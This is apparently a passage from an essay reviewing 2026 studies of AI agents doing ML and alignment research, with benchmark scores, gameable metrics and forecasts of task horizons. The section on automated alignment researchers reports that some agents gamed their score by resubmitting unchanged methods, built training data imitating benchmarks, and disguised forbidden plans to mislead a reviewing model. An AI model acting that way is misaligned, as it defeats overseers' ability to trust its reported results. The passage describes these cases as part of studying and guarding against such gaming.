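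An increase in reasoning effort is closer to a small capability gain. The average attempt scored 0.094 at the lowest effort, slightly worse than the unchanged algorithm, and 0.196 at the highest. The main difference was what the agents tried. Of the 263 attempts that made changes, 141 adjusted only things such as settings and running time, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and averaged 0.226. Attempts to change how the model learns made up 8% of all attempts at the lowest effort and 64% at the highest. The comparison is imperfect because some systems offer more effort levels than others, and Opus 5 was an exception to the trend, scoring best at medium effort.

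How an agent follows the score seems to matter less. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on the same 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4. The agents saw only a validation score, and a held-out test decided the result. The simplest agent makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Its average improvement, normalised for each task, was 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of the best agent, which explores a tree of alternatives.

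The simple agent did well where small changes often helped and got stuck where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like the simple one and branches out once it stops improving, and it beat all six. This supports the view that a flawed score helps most when the work divides into small, separately useful steps. Since every agent used the same model, the study doesn't show what a better model would have added.

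### Automated alignment researchers

The hidden evaluators in these benchmarks measure what the task is supposed to achieve. For the behaviour of AI models, even a good hidden test captures only part of what people want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could use such tests to train bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten failures:

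- giving in to a user's false belief
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- stating falsehoods under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, receive a score and share the result with the others. The score came from three to five public benchmarks. If a model scored s₀ on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, with 1 as the maximum, the method had closed this share of the gap:

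c = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes methods that neglect any one benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores about 0.20, though its ordinary average would be 0.60.

Chen and colleagues took several other precautions against gaming. The agents never saw any test questions and didn't know that one further benchmark existed. Before each method ran, a second model read its code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the trained model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check is lenient, because it catches only losses large enough to distinguish from noise.

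For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced almost all the failures in automated audits, in which one model tries over several turns to make another behave badly. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. Several scores with different flaws were evidently a much better guide than one.

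A monitor that read the agents' records after the runs confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

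The comparison with people favored the automated methods. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores would raise the result even if every method were equally good. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either, and see it more as a case for letting people build the benchmarks and agents search for methods.

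Another experiment was closer to the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the capabilities index, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the early version to 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Here the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, so the figure probably overstates how well it did.

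The study shows that agents can make real progress against gameable scores when someone guards the scores well. It doesn't show how quickly this ability appears, because Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the main experiment with weaker and stronger researchers. They also restrict their conclusion to failures that already have benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research is too vague to supervise this way. They say that even if no AI system sabotages the work, it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

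### Open-ended research questions

The same model did much worse when nobody supplied a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the data going into a certain kind of prediction model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

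The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all of the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

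The agents failed mainly because of poor choices. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial data, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that what it was looking for couldn't be found. One of the original authors called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

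The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which gave them a rough progress metric. Their own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of going back to look for a better idea.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could one day be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether this reviewer would have accepted a good one. A reviewer that rejects every paper would have given the same verdicts and would have a Youden's index of zero.

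Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a stronger scaffold, OpenAI's own, and saw nearly all the same failures, though Sol did find a more realistic dataset. Sol also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, which left little money for writing the paper. Earlier trial runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, so more reasoning did improve the work, but not enough to get it accepted. As with the reproduction experiment that models kept failing until GPT-5, a simple accept-or-reject verdict would hide this progress.

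Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had strong views on how to answer their own questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the reviewers complained about basic matters, such as badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow, and bias alone seems unlikely to account for these complaints.

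### Does checkability predict success?

If easy checking explains why AI systems do so well on some tasks, they should do better on easily checked tasks than on other tasks of the same length. In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's data tested this on METR's task suite. For each task, the researcher took the average success rate of four recent models and subtracted the rate expected for a task of that length. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could check a good approximation of its score with little effort and whether the task needed new ideas.

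The ratings explained very little. Before the full analysis, the researcher had named three features as the most promising, one of them close to Greenblatt's ESNI class but without the restriction to software. All three had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Only one other feature, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, gave a significant result in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

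The researcher still believes that AI systems are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others, and blames the null result mostly on the method. All of METR's tasks are graded automatically, and most come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they vary less in how easily they can be checked than tasks in general do. Results on them could easily fail to show a large difference between how well AI systems rebuild a program and how well they plan a research project. The ratings were also only lightly checked, the estimates of how long each task takes a person are uncertain, and a model that cheats on a task gets zero even if it could have solved it honestly.

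Even so, the result counts against the simple view that easy checking is the main thing that matters. The researcher guesses that models do best on tasks that resemble their training and that can be done through small improvements. Easy checking helps models make small improvements, but many easily checked tasks still require an agent to discard a half-working solution and start again.

OpenAI's own figures for real research tasks provide a second piece of contrary evidence. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads them as showing that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. At the usual rate, the capabilities index would have risen by about 7 points over those months. Even if a gain of that size can have a large effect on work that is hard to check, it had no visible effect on these tasks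 at 80% reliability.

However, an 80% horizon is a demanding measure. With the shape parameters that *On economics of A(S)I agents* gives for leading models, 15 minutes at 80% would correspond to roughly 50 to 100 minutes at 50%. The 50% horizon could have grown while the 80% horizon stayed flat, if models got better at long tasks but kept failing on the same short ones. Researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as they improved. The figures wouldn't support Greenblatt's claim in either case, but these possibilities mean that a flat trend at one success rate can't settle it.

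### Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on ESNI tasks by December, and the public evidence so far doesn't show a horizon that long. Epoch AI thinks the hardest MirrorCode programs would take a person months, so an agent could solve all of them without demonstrating a horizon of years. In the published results, eight of the 25 programs had never been perfectly rebuilt by any model, but those results are out of date because they come from models older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

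Greenblatt's own trials used bigger projects, on which he estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. If "years" in his forecast means at least two, the agents would have to do roughly two to eight times as much to reach the bottom of the forecast range.

His forecast that the 90% horizon would still be only hours or days looks more plausible. All the models in the June comparison reliably rebuilt MirrorCode's small programs, while the best of them failed on 44% of tasks overall. We would expect this pattern if models were dependable only on fairly short tasks but occasionally succeeded on much longer ones. But three attempts per task are too few to measure 90% reliability. A model with a 90% success rate on a task would pass all three attempts 73% of the time, and one with a 70% success rate would still do so 34% of the time.
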